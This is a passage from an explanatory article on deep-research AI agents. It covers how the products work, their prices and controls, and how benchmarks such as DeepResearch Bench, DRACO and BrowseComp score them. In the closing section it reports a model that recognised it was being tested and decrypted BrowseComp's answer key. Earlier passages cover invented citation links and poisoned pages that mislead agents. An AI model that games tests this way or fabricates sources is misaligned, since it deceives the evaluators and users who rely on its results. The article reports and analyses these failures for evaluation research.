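Duplicated work came mostly from vague instructions. Given a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. In response, Anthropic had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. It also added rules to the prompts for how much effort to use: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex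 research.

Agents also tended to write long, specific queries that returned little, so Anthropic told them to begin with short, broad ones. Anthropic's automated grader had a criterion for source quality, but human testers were the ones who noticed that the agents tended to choose content farms (sites that publish cheaply produced articles to rank well in search engines) over lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs. Adding guidance on sources to the prompts helped. The original behaviour would have been convenient for anyone who wanted to influence a research agent, because money and effort can raise a site's search ranking.

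The article describes one weakness that prompts could not fix. The lead agent waited for a whole batch of subagents to finish before it continued, and it could not steer them while they worked. The subagents also could not coordinate with each other. If the subagent studying supplier B discovers that B and C buy their cells from the same factory, the subagent studying C will not find out before it has finished its own search. Anthropic advised against multi-agent systems for work in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and gave most programming tasks as an example.

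Much therefore depends on how the lead agent divides the question. Assigning one subagent to each supplier would keep B's safety certificate and the news about its new plant together, while dividing the work into safety, news and prices would separate them, as AI-Q's specialists might. Nobody can be certain before the research begins which division will suit the question.

Like OpenAI's agent, each of Anthropic's subagents runs a loop of searching and reasoning, and a company could use a model with OpenAI's kind of training as a subagent. The published accounts differ mainly in how each company got its system to organise its work. OpenAI relied on training, while Anthropic's engineers called prompts their main tool for improving the agents' behaviour. Prompts are quicker to change and easier to inspect, but training can produce habits that nobody thought to write down, including bad ones.

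### Gemini's plan and its price list

Google's Gemini app still lets the user edit a research plan before the work starts, according to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*. The app shows the agent's thoughts during the run, according to Google's product overview. ChatGPT now also proposes a plan that the user can change and shows its progress, and it lets the user interrupt to adjust the focus or the sources.

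A plan lets the user catch a misunderstanding early. The analyst might see that the agent intends to compare batteries for electric cars and correct it before it spends ten minutes on them. But the user approves the plan before the agent has done most of its reading, so approval gives little control over later queries that depend on what the agent finds.

Google also sells the agent to developers, who can build it into their own software. VentureBeat reported on the first preview, from December 2025. Two versions dated April 2026 have since taken its place, and Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, the developer guide as of November 2026, gives unusually concrete estimates for them:

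| | Deep Research | Deep Research Max |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Speed and efficiency | Maximum comprehensiveness |
| Search queries per task | About 80 | Up to about 160 |
| Tokens read | About 250,000 | Up to about 900,000 |
| Tokens written | About 60,000 | Up to about 80,000 |
| Cost per task | $1 to $3 | $3 to $7 |

Max can make twice as many searches as the standard version and read more than three times as much, but it writes only a third more. Most of the extra cost therefore comes from reading. This should make the research more thorough, but each page of the report also relies on more third-party text. Google expects most tasks to finish within 20 minutes and stops any that reach 60 minutes.

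In the developer version, approval of the plan is optional and off by default. That suits software that starts research automatically, but it means no person checks the direction of the work. A May 2026 version of Google's guide lists the agent's default tools as Google Search, a tool for reading web pages, and code execution. Developers can add a search of their own documents, and they can connect the agent to outside services through MCP, which AI-Q also uses. They can also restrict which of a service's tools the agent may call.

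### The products in late 2026

In February 2026, Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-5.2 and real-time controls* reported that OpenAI had replaced o3 and o4-mini with GPT-5.2 in deep research. By December, OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* referred only to "the latest models", with older ones available as an option. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 to all ChatGPT users on October 7, so deep research probably uses a GPT-6 model now.

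| | ChatGPT | Gemini app | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | "Latest", not named | Thinking for everyone, Pro for higher-tier subscribers | Not named |
| Private sources | Uploaded files and supported apps, such as Google Drive and SharePoint | Gmail, Drive, Chat, uploaded files, NotebookLM notebooks | Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs and other connected apps |
| Control over web sources | The user can list sites to search exclusively or to prioritise | The user can turn off Google Search | Web search must be on |
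| Usual run time | 5 to 30 minutes | 5 to 10 minutes, longer for complex reports | "Minutes" |
| What it costs the user | A number of tasks that depends on the plan | A share of a general usage allowance | A paid plan and a share of its usage allowance |

The entries come from different months. Google published the details of its models and run times in January 2026, and Neowin reported the run time for ChatGPT in February. The information on Claude comes from Anthropic's *Use research on Claude* as of June 2026.

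All three products at first searched mainly the web and gradually gained access to private material. Google (2025) added Gmail, Drive and Chat in November 2025, and suggested that a user could build a report on competitors from internal strategy memos. Anthropic started with the web and Google Workspace, then let Research search any application the user connects. OpenAI opened deep research to any app or MCP connection in February 2026.

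In the Gemini app, deep research uses only Google Search until the user selects other sources. In ChatGPT, it can automatically use any connected app that supports it, if the app's permissions and the workspace's settings allow this. An analyst who connected her company's document store months ago for another purpose may therefore give a research task access to it without deciding to. OpenAI limits the agent to reading from these apps, so it cannot use them to send an email or change a file. However, it can still include information from a private document in a web search, as the first section described.

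Restricting web access is the most direct way to reduce that risk, and ChatGPT offers the finest control over it. The analyst could limit the search to the certifier's register and two trade magazines, which would exclude the riders' forum and supplier C's own site. She would also lose the complaints about late deliveries, which no official source publishes. In Gemini, she could turn off Google Search and use only the company's memos. Claude's Research feature does not work without web search, so she could not limit it to the memos. Google advises developers to be cautious when an agent that summarises sensitive internal data can also browse the web.

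Prices for consumers are hard to compare because the companies increasingly charge for research as part of general use. OpenAI initially gave Pro subscribers up to 100 queries a month. In April 2025 it raised this to 250, with 25 for Plus subscribers and 5 for free users. It did this by adding a cheaper version of the agent, which took over when users reached their limit for the full version. OpenAI no longer lists the limits in its help article and instead refers users to a counter in the product.

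Google also used to limit the number of reports. In April 2026, according to Google, free users had 5 a month and subscribers had between 12 and 120 a day. On May 17 it switched to limits based on computing use, which refresh every five hours until the user reaches a weekly maximum. Subscribers get multiples of the standard limits, but Google does not say how many reports these allow. Anthropic does not set a separate limit for Research either, but warns that it uses up the normal allowance faster. How much faster depends on the task. The blog post *Claude.AI Pro Plan quotas too small for deep research* (2026) reports that the $20-a-month plan allowed at most one successful research question per session, and that two questions used up a whole session without finishing. This is one customer's experience in May 2026, but it fits Anthropic's earlier figure of 15 times the tokens of a chat.

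### What outsiders cannot see

Users of these products see the finished report, its citations and some account of the process. ChatGPT provides a list of sources and an activity history. Gemini shows the agent's thoughts, and developers can request summaries of its reasoning, which are off by default. None of the companies describes these as a complete record of the agent's queries, the pages it opened and the exact text it received. In a system with subagents, a complete record would also have to include their instructions and the findings they returned.

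Without a log of the agent's run, an outsider who finds a mistake in a report often cannot tell what caused it. The search engine may have missed the right page or ranked it too low, the agent may have misread the page, or a subagent may have left out the crucial detail. When users complained that agents were missing obvious information, Anthropic's own engineers could not explain the failures until they added full tracing, a detailed log of each run. Someone who runs AI-Q can keep such logs, but a customer of a closed product has to rely on the company to investigate.

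Citations do not fill the gap, because they show what the agent used, but not what it read and rejected or what influenced its searches. A fake news item, like the one about a fire at B's plant, could steer the research even if the final report cites only genuine sources.

Changes to the products make outside testing harder still. ChatGPT's deep research used a different model in March 2026 than in January, and the web had changed as well. Because the default is "the latest models", a result from a closed agent needs a date, and a later failure to reproduce it may be due to a new model, a new safeguard or different search results.

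## DeepResearch Bench: how written reports are scored and ranked

Outsiders can seldom see how a closed agent did its research, so they mostly have to judge it by its report. DeepResearch Bench, the leaderboard that NVIDIA's AI-Q led in March 2026, uses open questions, which have no answer key. A judge model therefore marks the agent's report and a second report on the same question, and the agent's score depends on how the two marks compare.

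To find out what people want researched, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, began with 96,147 questions that users had put to a chatbot with web search. A language model picked out 44,019 that called for repeated searching and a report, and sorted them into 22 fields, such as finance, software, history and travel. The team then asked people with doctorates or more than five years' experience to write new tasks, and kept 100 in roughly the same proportions, half in Chinese and half in English. (FutureSearch's *Deep Research Bench Leaderboard Goes Live* describes a different benchmark with almost the same name. It has 91 tasks with known answers and a stored copy of part of the web.)

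### How RACE scores a report

Du and colleagues' scoring method, RACE, uses four fixed dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following (whether the report sticks to the topic and answers the question) and readability. For each task, the judge model first assigns a weight to each dimension several times, and the software averages the results. The judge then writes specific criteria for each dimension and assigns each criterion a weight. For the analyst's battery comparison, one criterion might be whether the report gives delivery times for all three suppliers.

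Before the judge sees the agent's report, the software strips out the citation formatting, because long or complicated citations can disturb the scoring. The judge then reads the report beside a reference report on the same task and marks both on every criterion. Google's Gemini Deep Research wrote the reference reports in April 2025. Finally, the software combines the marks into one weighted total for each report and calculates the score:

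*S* = *T* / (*T* + *R*)

Here *T* is the total for the agent's report (the target) and *R* the total for the reference. The leaderboard multiplies *S* by 100, so a report that is exactly as good as the reference scores 50. Suppose the judge marks the battery comparison out of 10 as follows:

| Dimension | Weight | Agent's report | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
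| Insight | 0.35 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Instruction-following | 0.20 | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Weighted total | | 8.89 | 7.00 |

The score is 8.89 / (8.89 + 7.00), or 55.95 after multiplying by 100, which is the figure NVIDIA published for AI-Q. For a single report, this score means that the judge rated the agent's work about 1.27 times as highly as the reference. But AI-Q's 55.95 is an average over the whole benchmark, and an agent that does much better than the reference on some tasks and worse on others can get the same score with an average ratio above 1.27.

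The formula also compresses high scores. In the example, a report with a perfect 10 on every dimension would score only 58.8, because the reference scored 7. If the reference had scored 8, the maximum would be 55.6. The leading systems therefore cluster in the mid-fifties, and Du and colleagues advise readers to look at ranks and proportional differences instead of absolute scores.

RACE scores each report against a reference because judges that marked reports one at a time gave nearly all of them high marks. It matched human experts' preferences on 71.33% of 300 pairs of reports, but on only 66.56% without the reference. Removing all the weights but keeping the reference lowered agreement to 71.11%, a difference of less than one pair, so the task-specific weights seem to contribute very little.

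An agent that runs today can read more than a year of web pages that did not exist when Gemini wrote the reference, so some of the agent's lead may come from newer information rather than better research.

A bigger gap is that none of RACE's four dimensions measures accuracy. Du and colleagues describe no step where the judge opens a source. The judge may detect a claim that contradicts the reference report or information from its training, but it would probably treat supplier C's false delivery time as a useful detail.

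### FACT: whether the links support the claims

Du and colleagues built a second method, FACT, to check citations. A judge model pairs each claim in the report with the link cited for it. If several claims with the same link state the same fact, the judge keeps only one. The software then downloads the text of each linked page, and the judge decides whether the page supports the claim. On a sample of 100 pairs, the judge agreed with human checkers on 96% of the pairs they called supported and 92% of those they called unsupported.

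FACT produces two numbers. Citation accuracy is the share of pairs that the pages support, calculated for each report and then averaged. The number of effective citations is the average count of supported pairs per report. A claim with no link does not enter either figure. These were the results for four agents in spring 2025:

| Agent | RACE score | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report |
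|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.88 | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.98 | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.25 | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.24 | 83.6% | 8.2 |

The two agents with the best reports had the lowest citation accuracy. This did not hurt their ranking, because the leaderboard orders systems by RACE alone. The benchmark's README lists FACT results as recommended but optional for new submissions.

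### Invented links and false sources

FACT does not distinguish a real page that fails to support a claim from a page that never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) looked for invented links in reports that ten models and agents wrote for DeepResearch Bench. They tried to open each link and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy, and otherwise concluded that the model had probably invented the address.

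By this test, between 3% and 13% of the links were invented. Gemini Deep Research had the highest rate, with 13.3% of its 11,309 links invented and another 5.2% stale. For OpenAI's agent, 3.5% were invented and another 6.6% were stale. Gemini also had the best RACE score in the original paper, and RACE could hardly have penalised it for inventing links. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may have cited only pages it had visited, but they could not check this from outside.

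These estimates are rough. Rao and colleagues call them lower bounds, partly because they left out links to sites that blocked their software. But they acknowledge that the archive is incomplete, so a real page it never saved would count as invented. The reports date from spring 2025, so the rates may not hold for current products.

Invented links are also fairly easy to prevent. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a small program that checks whether a link works and, if not, whether the archive has a copy, so the models could correct their own answers. The share of confirmed dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For another 10% to 20% of links, the check was inconclusive, often because a site blocked the program or required payment. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the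 program had already flagged.

A working link can still lead to a false page. Rao and colleagues' test would pass a link to the planted forum comment about supplier C, and FACT would count it as an effective citation, slightly improving the agent's result. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) object in *DeepResearch Bench II* that several benchmarks, including their own earlier one, check whether a source supports a claim, which does not establish that the claim is correct. Establishing that requires knowing the answer independently or assessing the source, for example by asking who wrote the page and whether anyone without a stake in the matter confirms it. Researchers have got agents to cite poisoned forum threads, as the section on WARP describes.

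### The change of judge in May 2026

RACE's official judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro until Google announced that it would withdraw the model in June 2026. The maintainers tested three replacements on 200 reports from the original paper, one by each of four agents on each of the 50 Chinese tasks. Three human experts had already marked the reports on each task. In May they chose GPT-5.5 as the new judge. According to their README, it scored 71.82 for agreement with humans, compared with 68.78 for agreement between humans.

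The two figures measure different things. The 71.82 is the average of four measures, three of which are correlations between the judge's marks and the experts'. The 68.78 appears to be a pairwise agreement rate (how often two parties prefer the same report in a pair), as the corresponding figure was in the original paper. It should therefore be compared with GPT-5.5's pairwise rate of 73.00, which favours GPT-5.5 more than the published comparison does.

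Even so, this does not show that GPT-5.5 is a better judge than an expert. The maintainers compared it with the average of three experts' marks, which is less erratic than one expert's marks and so easier to agree with. GPT-5.5 beat the runner-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro, by about five pairs out of 300, and the test included no English tasks.

The choice of agents matters most when interpreting the human test, which used four agents from spring 2025 with average RACE scores from about 40 to 49. It is much easier to distinguish a report that scores 40 from one that scores 49 than to rank the leading systems of 2026, which often differ by a few tenths of a point. The test is therefore decent evidence that RACE can separate strong agents from weak ones, but it provides little evidence about which agent should rank first.

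The original four agents rank in the same order under the new judge, GPT-5.5, with scores of 49.98, 47.84, 43.05 and 41.22. Gemini is still first and OpenAI second, and Gemini's lead grew slightly even though the judge is an OpenAI model.

After the judge changed, the maintainers rescored the systems from the original paper but asked all other entrants to contact them and resubmit. Scores from the two judges are not comparable, and since June the maintainers have kept only the GPT-5.5 list up to date.

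AI-Q had lost first place before then. According to the April README for *DeepResearch Bench*, an agent called Cellcog Max took the lead on March 20 with 56.13. Grep Deep Research passed it on April 13 with 56.23, and Xiaoyi DeepResearch reached 57.00 three days later. All these scores come from the old judge.

*LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat team, 2026) reproduces the official GPT-5.5 list as of September 14. ATH-Voicepica-DeepResearch led with 55.99, followed by cellcog-max with 55.78 and SPIA DeepResearch with 55.12. AI-Q, Grep and Xiaoyi were not among the 14 entries. We can't infer anything about their quality from this, because a system drops off the list if its makers do not resubmit it.

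The official ranking also lacked current versions of most of the famous products, since its entries for OpenAI and Gemini date from the original paper. The LongCat team at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, ran newer versions itself and reported scores of 55.25 for its own system, 54.95 for ChatGPT, 53.43 for Claude and 50.21 for Gemini. The Gemini score probably understates what Google can do, because the team used a Flash model, one of Google's faster and cheaper models. The team also warns that its figures do not establish statistical significance.

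### Yes-or-no requirements: DeepResearch Bench II

Li and colleagues, who include the makers of the first benchmark, set out to test what a report says. They collected 132 review articles and reports by experts and turned each into a research task with a rubric. A language model drafted the rubric's requirements from the article. The team then checked the article against them and had the model start again if it met fewer than 90% of the requirements on facts or on analysis. Human annotators revised the remaining requirements, and specialists spent more than 400 hours on a final review. This produced 9,430 yes-or-no requirements, about 71 per task. A report's score is the share it meets.

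The requirements contain the answers, so the judge only has to look for them in the text, which is much easier than assessing insight. For example, Li and colleagues require the report to attribute the loss of labour in small cities to a mismatch in the structure of jobs, which is the reason the experts found. If the requirement were only that the report give reasons, a confident but wrong explanation would satisfy it unless the judge knew the subject. On ten reports that humans had also checked, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the humans on 91.75% of the requirements.

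When the benchmark appeared in January 2026, OpenAI's o3-based agent had the highest overall score, 45.40%. It met 89% of the requirements on presentation but only 40% of those on finding information. Grok's agent was among the best at presentation, with 91%, but came sixth out of eight overall. This is good evidence that current agents write better than they research, and that a well-presented report can be missing more than half of what an expert would include.

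The method has blind spots of its own. A report gets no credit for a correct finding that the source article lacks. If it adds a false delivery time that no requirement mentions, it loses nothing. An agent can also find the source article online and copy from it. The maintainers publish a list of articles to block and withhold credit when a report cites one, though Li and colleagues admit that they cannot fully prevent leaks in closed products. (The section on BrowseComp returns to leaked answers.)

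DeepResearch Bench has also changed its judge to GPT-5.5. In September, its official list had only five systems, all from the original study. o3 was still first at 43.00, and AI-Q's score of 54.50 was not listed. The top score on Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II*, an outside version with 130 of the tasks, is 56.1%. So agents have improved since January, but they still miss more than two-fifths of the criteria.

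Some newer benchmarks have far more requirements. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has 44,102 requirements for 144 cases, or about 300 each, and the best of 16 agents scored 57.04% for coverage. People cannot write that many by hand, so software derives them from Wikipedia. This saves human work, but it makes the answer key depend on pages that anyone can edit.

### DRACO: a company ranks its own product

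Perplexity, which sells one of the agents in these rankings, published its own benchmark, *DRACO*, in February 2026. Zhong and colleagues started with 1,000 requests from Perplexity users who had been unhappy with an earlier answer. A language model removed personal details and made the requests more specific, often by adding countries, years or companies to compare. The team kept 100 tasks, all in English. Twenty-six specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, helped write the rubrics, which average 39 criteria per task.

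About half of DRACO's criteria concern factual accuracy. Of the 3,934 criteria, 415 have negative weights, so a report can lose points for a mistake. The largest penalty is 500 points, for dangerous medical recommendations, while a correct fact earns at most 20. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria a report meets, divided by the sum of all the positive weights, with a minimum of 0. DRACO's main advantage over both DeepResearch Benches is that padding a report with doubtful claims can lower its score.

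Perplexity's agent, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, came first with 70.5%. Gemini's agent scored 59.0% and OpenAI's o3-based agent 52.1%. The HBS AI Institute lists one of the benchmark's authors as a Harvard Business School professor and the others as Perplexity staff, so readers could fairly ask whether the company built a test that it would win.

Some features of the design worked against Perplexity. The requests came from users who had been disappointed with its product. The team sent a task's rubric back for revision when Perplexity's agent scored above 90%, which happened with about 45% of the tasks. The tasks and rubrics are public, so a competitor can repeat the test.

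The choice of systems to compare is a stronger reason for doubt. Perplexity ran its agent on a model released that same month, whereas the OpenAI agent dated from June 2025. Claude was tested as an ordinary model with search and code tools, because Anthropic does not offer its Research feature to developers. The most informative comparison is between Perplexity's agent and Opus 4.6 with those tools, which scored 59.8%, or 10.7 points lower. That gap is a reasonable estimate of what Perplexity's own engineering adds on tasks like those of its users. The 18-point lead over OpenAI reflects both that engineering and a newer model.

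DRACO also provides unusually good evidence on how much the judge matters, because Zhong and colleagues scored the same systems with three judges:

| System | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's agent, on Opus 4.6 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 50.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with tools | 59.8 | 70.1 | 42.7 |
| Gemini's agent | 59.0 | 61.4 | 37.8 |
| OpenAI's agent, on o3 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 31.7 |
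| Claude Opus 4.5 with tools | 46.7 | 58.7 | 31.9 |

The top places in the ranking are stable across judges but some lower ones are not, so Zhong and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that the order of the systems is stable. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, OpenAI's agent scores more than 5 points above Claude Opus 4.5. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, it scores more than 9 points below. Replacing the Gemini judge with the Claude judge raises the scores of the two plain Claude models by 10 and 12 points, and that of Gemini's agent by only 2. The Claude judge may favour text by other Claude models, or those models may write to the same standard it grades by. Either way, a company that grades its own models with its own judge has an advantage.

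Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a page that collects published scores, showed Anthropic's Claude models in the first four places in June. Anthropic had run the tests itself and used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. One of the four, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 80.4% there but 58.8% when another company, OpenRouter, tested it with a Gemini judge. The two tests may have differed in other ways too.

Self-testing does not always end in victory. On a private benchmark of Meituan's, the LongCat system came second to ChatGPT, by 76.04 to 76.59.

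| | DeepResearch Bench | DeepResearch Bench II | DRACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100, in Chinese and English | 132, in Chinese and English | 100, in English |
| Origin of the tasks | Experts, guided by chatbot queries | Articles by experts | Requests from Perplexity users |
| Basis of the score | Comparison with a reference report | About 71 yes-or-no requirements per task | About 39 weighted criteria per task |
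| Penalty for an added error | Only if the judge notices | None | Yes, if a negative criterion covers it |
| Role of citations | Separate score, not in the ranking | Part of presentation | About 12% of the criteria |

### Objections to the scores

Critics of these benchmarks worry that agents can earn points without doing better research. The simplest way would be to write more, since a longer report can satisfy more criteria. Results on DRACO ease this worry somewhat, since OpenAI's o3-based agent wrote almost three times as much as Perplexity's and scored 18 points lower. But DRACO deducts points for bad material, which RACE does not do directly. On DeepResearch Bench, the LongCat system beat ChatGPT by 0.30 points overall despite lower readability, and the LongCat team concedes that its reports can be long, dense or repetitive. Under RACE, broad coverage can evidently make up for a report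 being tiring to read. Measuring the effect of length properly would require giving the judge a long and a short report based on the same evidence.

The LongCat team tested the effect of style by scoring the same reports before and after its editing stage. NVIDIA did not publish such a comparison for AI-Q's refiner. Editing raised the score from 48.60 to 48.68 on a subset of DeepResearch Bench II, and from 78.00 to 79.14 on ResearchRubrics, another benchmark with criteria written by experts. Polish seems to gain little when the judge checks for a list of specific facts. The team did not repeat the test with RACE, where the judge scores insight and readability from a general impression and style could matter more.

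Tuning an agent to the judge is harder to rule out. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that learns to write rubrics. An agent trained with these rubrics as rewards did better on every RACE dimension than versions trained with other rubrics. RACE scores can't show whether the learned rubrics reflect what people want and the reports really improved, or whether the agent learned what scores well with a judge that works through a list of criteria.

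The change of judge could have helped show whether a system had merely adapted to what Gemini 2.5 Pro scores highly, because such a system should do worse under GPT-5.5. Cellcog Max scored 56.67 under the old judge in April and 55.78 under the new one in September, but the two versions of the system may differ, and most of the other leading systems were never resubmitted.

Public tasks make tuning cheap, because anyone can download all 100 questions, the criteria and the scoring program. Scoring with the original judge cost about 13 cents per task, so a developer could score a complete set of reports for about $13, change a prompt and try again. Publication also lets outsiders check the maintainers' work, and Rao and colleagues' audit was possible only because the reports were available. A second, secret set of tasks would preserve most of these benefits and expose systems that had adapted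 to the public ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest generating new tasks regularly, which would serve the same purpose, but DRACO itself is still a fixed public set.

To enter DeepResearch Bench, developers email the maintainers their finished reports, a link to the product or its code, and a temporary key that lets the maintainers run GPT-5.5 at the developer's expense. The maintainers can therefore confirm the score instead of relying on the developer's own figure. But they cannot tell from the reports alone how the developer produced them. A developer could run an agent five times and send the best result for each task, or correct the reports by hand. If the system is open source, others can repeat the work. For a closed product, the maintainers require only a link to the product or its programming interface, and the product may have changed by the time anyone tries it.

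None of these leaderboards tests agents against an adversary who plants misleading pages or hides instructions in sources, though agents may encounter marketing and falsehoods on the ordinary web. The scores also don't account for what an agent reveals in its search queries. An agent that believed everything it read could do well on DeepResearch Bench II, because the benchmark's requirements come from expert articles whose findings honest pages often repeat. DRACO penalizes false claims and gives credit for primary sources, which would catch some of the damage from a bad page, but only where the specialists wrote a criterion that covers it.

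## BrowseComp: ranking agents on questions with short answers

BrowseComp, which Jason Wei, Zhiqing Sun and other OpenAI researchers published in April 2025, tests agents on 1,266 questions that each have one short, definite answer. The questions cover subjects such as science, history, politics and entertainment, and an agent's score is the share it answers correctly. A judge model only checks whether the agent's answer matches the stored one. This largely avoids two problems with marking long reports, where style can affect the marks and the judge model usually can't determine whether the claims are true.

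The answers are hard to find but easy to check. According to *FALCA* (2026), a paper on training search agents, an agent can seldom find them by searching for the question's own words. It often has to reword its queries several times, combine facts from different pages and discard candidates that meet only some of the conditions.

### Building a question backwards

A writer can produce such a question by starting from the answer. For example, the answer might be Marta Havel, a fictional engineer. A patent register shows that she patented a bicycle brake in 1931. A chess club's history lists her as a regional champion, and a local newspaper mentions that the school where she taught later burned down. The writer leaves out the names and makes the facts vaguer: "Which engineer patented a bicycle brake between 1925 and 1935, won a regional chess title, and taught at a school that later burned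 down?"

Anyone who has Havel's name can confirm all three facts in a few minutes. An agent that has only the question faces hundreds of brake patents and thousands of chess champions, and no single page connects them. It may have to check the patent holders one by one, and most will not be chess champions.

*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean benchmark built the same way, calls this type of question "parallel-branching" because one answer has to satisfy several independent conditions. In its other type, "multi-hop", the agent needs each finding for the next search. For example, the writer could ask who designed the school where the engineer taught. The agent would then have to identify Havel, then the school, then the architect. Of the 300 verified Korean questions, 140 are parallel-branching and 160 are multi-hop.

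Working backwards guarantees that Havel fits the clues, but another engineer might fit them too, and an agent that gave that engineer's name would get no credit. To rule out a second match, the writer would have to do the same exhaustive search that makes the question hard.

*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that BrowseComp's question writers also confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's deep research could not solve their questions. The questions were therefore chosen to be hard for the agents of early 2025, which partly explains the low scores at that time.

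### Scores in 2026

Less than a year later, Anthropic's models answered most of the questions. Anthropic gives the scores for Claude Opus 4.6 in that model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, and Anthropic does the same for the smaller Sonnet 4.6:

| | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.73% | 86.57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.01% | 82.07% |

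Each single-agent figure is the model's highest score across several configurations. Adding agents raised Opus's score by less than 3 points and Sonnet's by 8, which cut the gap between the models by more than half. Sonnet with several agents scored almost as well as a single Opus agent, so a table that lists only the model and the score can mislead.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, shows a similar pattern. A master agent with specialised helpers scored higher on deep search than a single agent using any of three methods for trimming its context, and the ranking of the four setups closely followed the number of steps each took. This agrees with Anthropic's earlier finding that the number of tokens used explained most of the variance on BrowseComp, so a high score partly reflects how much computing the developer paid for.

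By May 2026, *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) described headline scores on web question-answering benchmarks as largely saturated, with current products close to the maximum. Small differences between the leading products then mean little. On 1,266 questions, a score near 85% has a standard error of about one percentage point from the choice of questions alone, and when scores are this high, a few ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers can decide which product ranks first.

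Smaller versions are even less precise. Running the whole test is expensive, especially for university groups, so *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* introduced a version with 120 questions, 60 for developing an agent and 60 for testing it. Each test question is therefore worth 1.7 points.

### What a right answer shows about a report

A correct answer is good evidence that the agent kept searching, recognised the right page and rejected near misses, while a finished report is much weaker evidence. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) makes this criticism of DeepResearch Bench, so using both kinds of test makes sense.

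The analyst's question about battery suppliers, however, can't be answered with a single name. The agent has to decide what to compare, choose between a delivery time of six weeks and one of fourteen, and tell her what remains uncertain. *DeepWeb-Bench* places such work at the far end of a spectrum, beyond short-answer search, because the agent has to reconcile its sources and often calculate new figures from them.

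The clues in a BrowseComp question also help protect the agent from bad pages. If a false page credits the brake to somebody else, the agent can check whether that person won a chess title and taught at a school that burned down. The analyst's question contains nothing that contradicts supplier C's claim to deliver in four weeks, so an agent could be excellent at checking candidates against a list of conditions and still believe that claim.

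Getting the answer right doesn't guarantee good citations either. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared the documents agents cited with those that human annotators had marked as evidence. GPT-5, the most accurate model tested, got 70% of the questions right with the better of two search tools. On average it cited 62% of the evidence documents, and about a sixth of its citations were to documents the annotators had not marked.

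Short answers make it possible to measure confidence, which is difficult with a long report. Chen and colleagues asked each agent to give its confidence as a percentage, then compared this with how often it was right. The mismatch between the two, called the calibration error, was 9% for GPT-5 and 55% for GPT-4.1 when they used the better search tool. For someone who has to act on a report, a model with well-calibrated confidence may be more useful than one that is right slightly more often.

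A model may also have learned an answer in training, a concern expressed in the title of a 2026 paper, *LiveBrowseComp: Are Search Agents Searching, or Just Verifying What They Already Know?* If a model remembers Havel, it can look up her name and confirm that she fits the clues, which is far easier than finding her.

### When the answers are on the web

Agents tested on BrowseComp normally search the live web, so two agents tested a month apart do not search the same pages. A page that held a clue may have changed or disappeared, and the search engine may rank results differently.

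The test's answers can also appear online. Anthropic's engineers have seen them in academic papers, blog posts and issues on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A researcher who publishes a question and its answer as an example creates a page that matches the question almost perfectly. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (Yang et al., 2026) observes that exposure grows as more people use the benchmark, because each new paper, leaderboard and log can reveal more of it.

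Researchers call this search-time contamination. In ordinary contamination, a model has seen the test during training. At search time, even a model that finished training before the leak can find the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels:

- **Metadata leakage:** the search results include addresses that contain the name of the benchmark or a question's identifier. The agent has not opened a page yet, but its search has already moved from the subject to the test.
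- **Question-context leakage:** the agent finds benchmark material that narrows the search without giving the answer outright.
- **Explicit answer leakage:** the answer itself is on the page, and the agent only has to copy it.

One run can involve more than one level, for example if a revealing address leads to a page with the answer.

Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was taking BrowseComp and decrypted the benchmark's answers. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*, an unsigned summary of the findings, the model did not know beforehand which test it was taking, but became suspicious because the question was extremely specific. One such run used 40.5 million tokens, about forty times what Google estimates for its most thorough research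 tasks.

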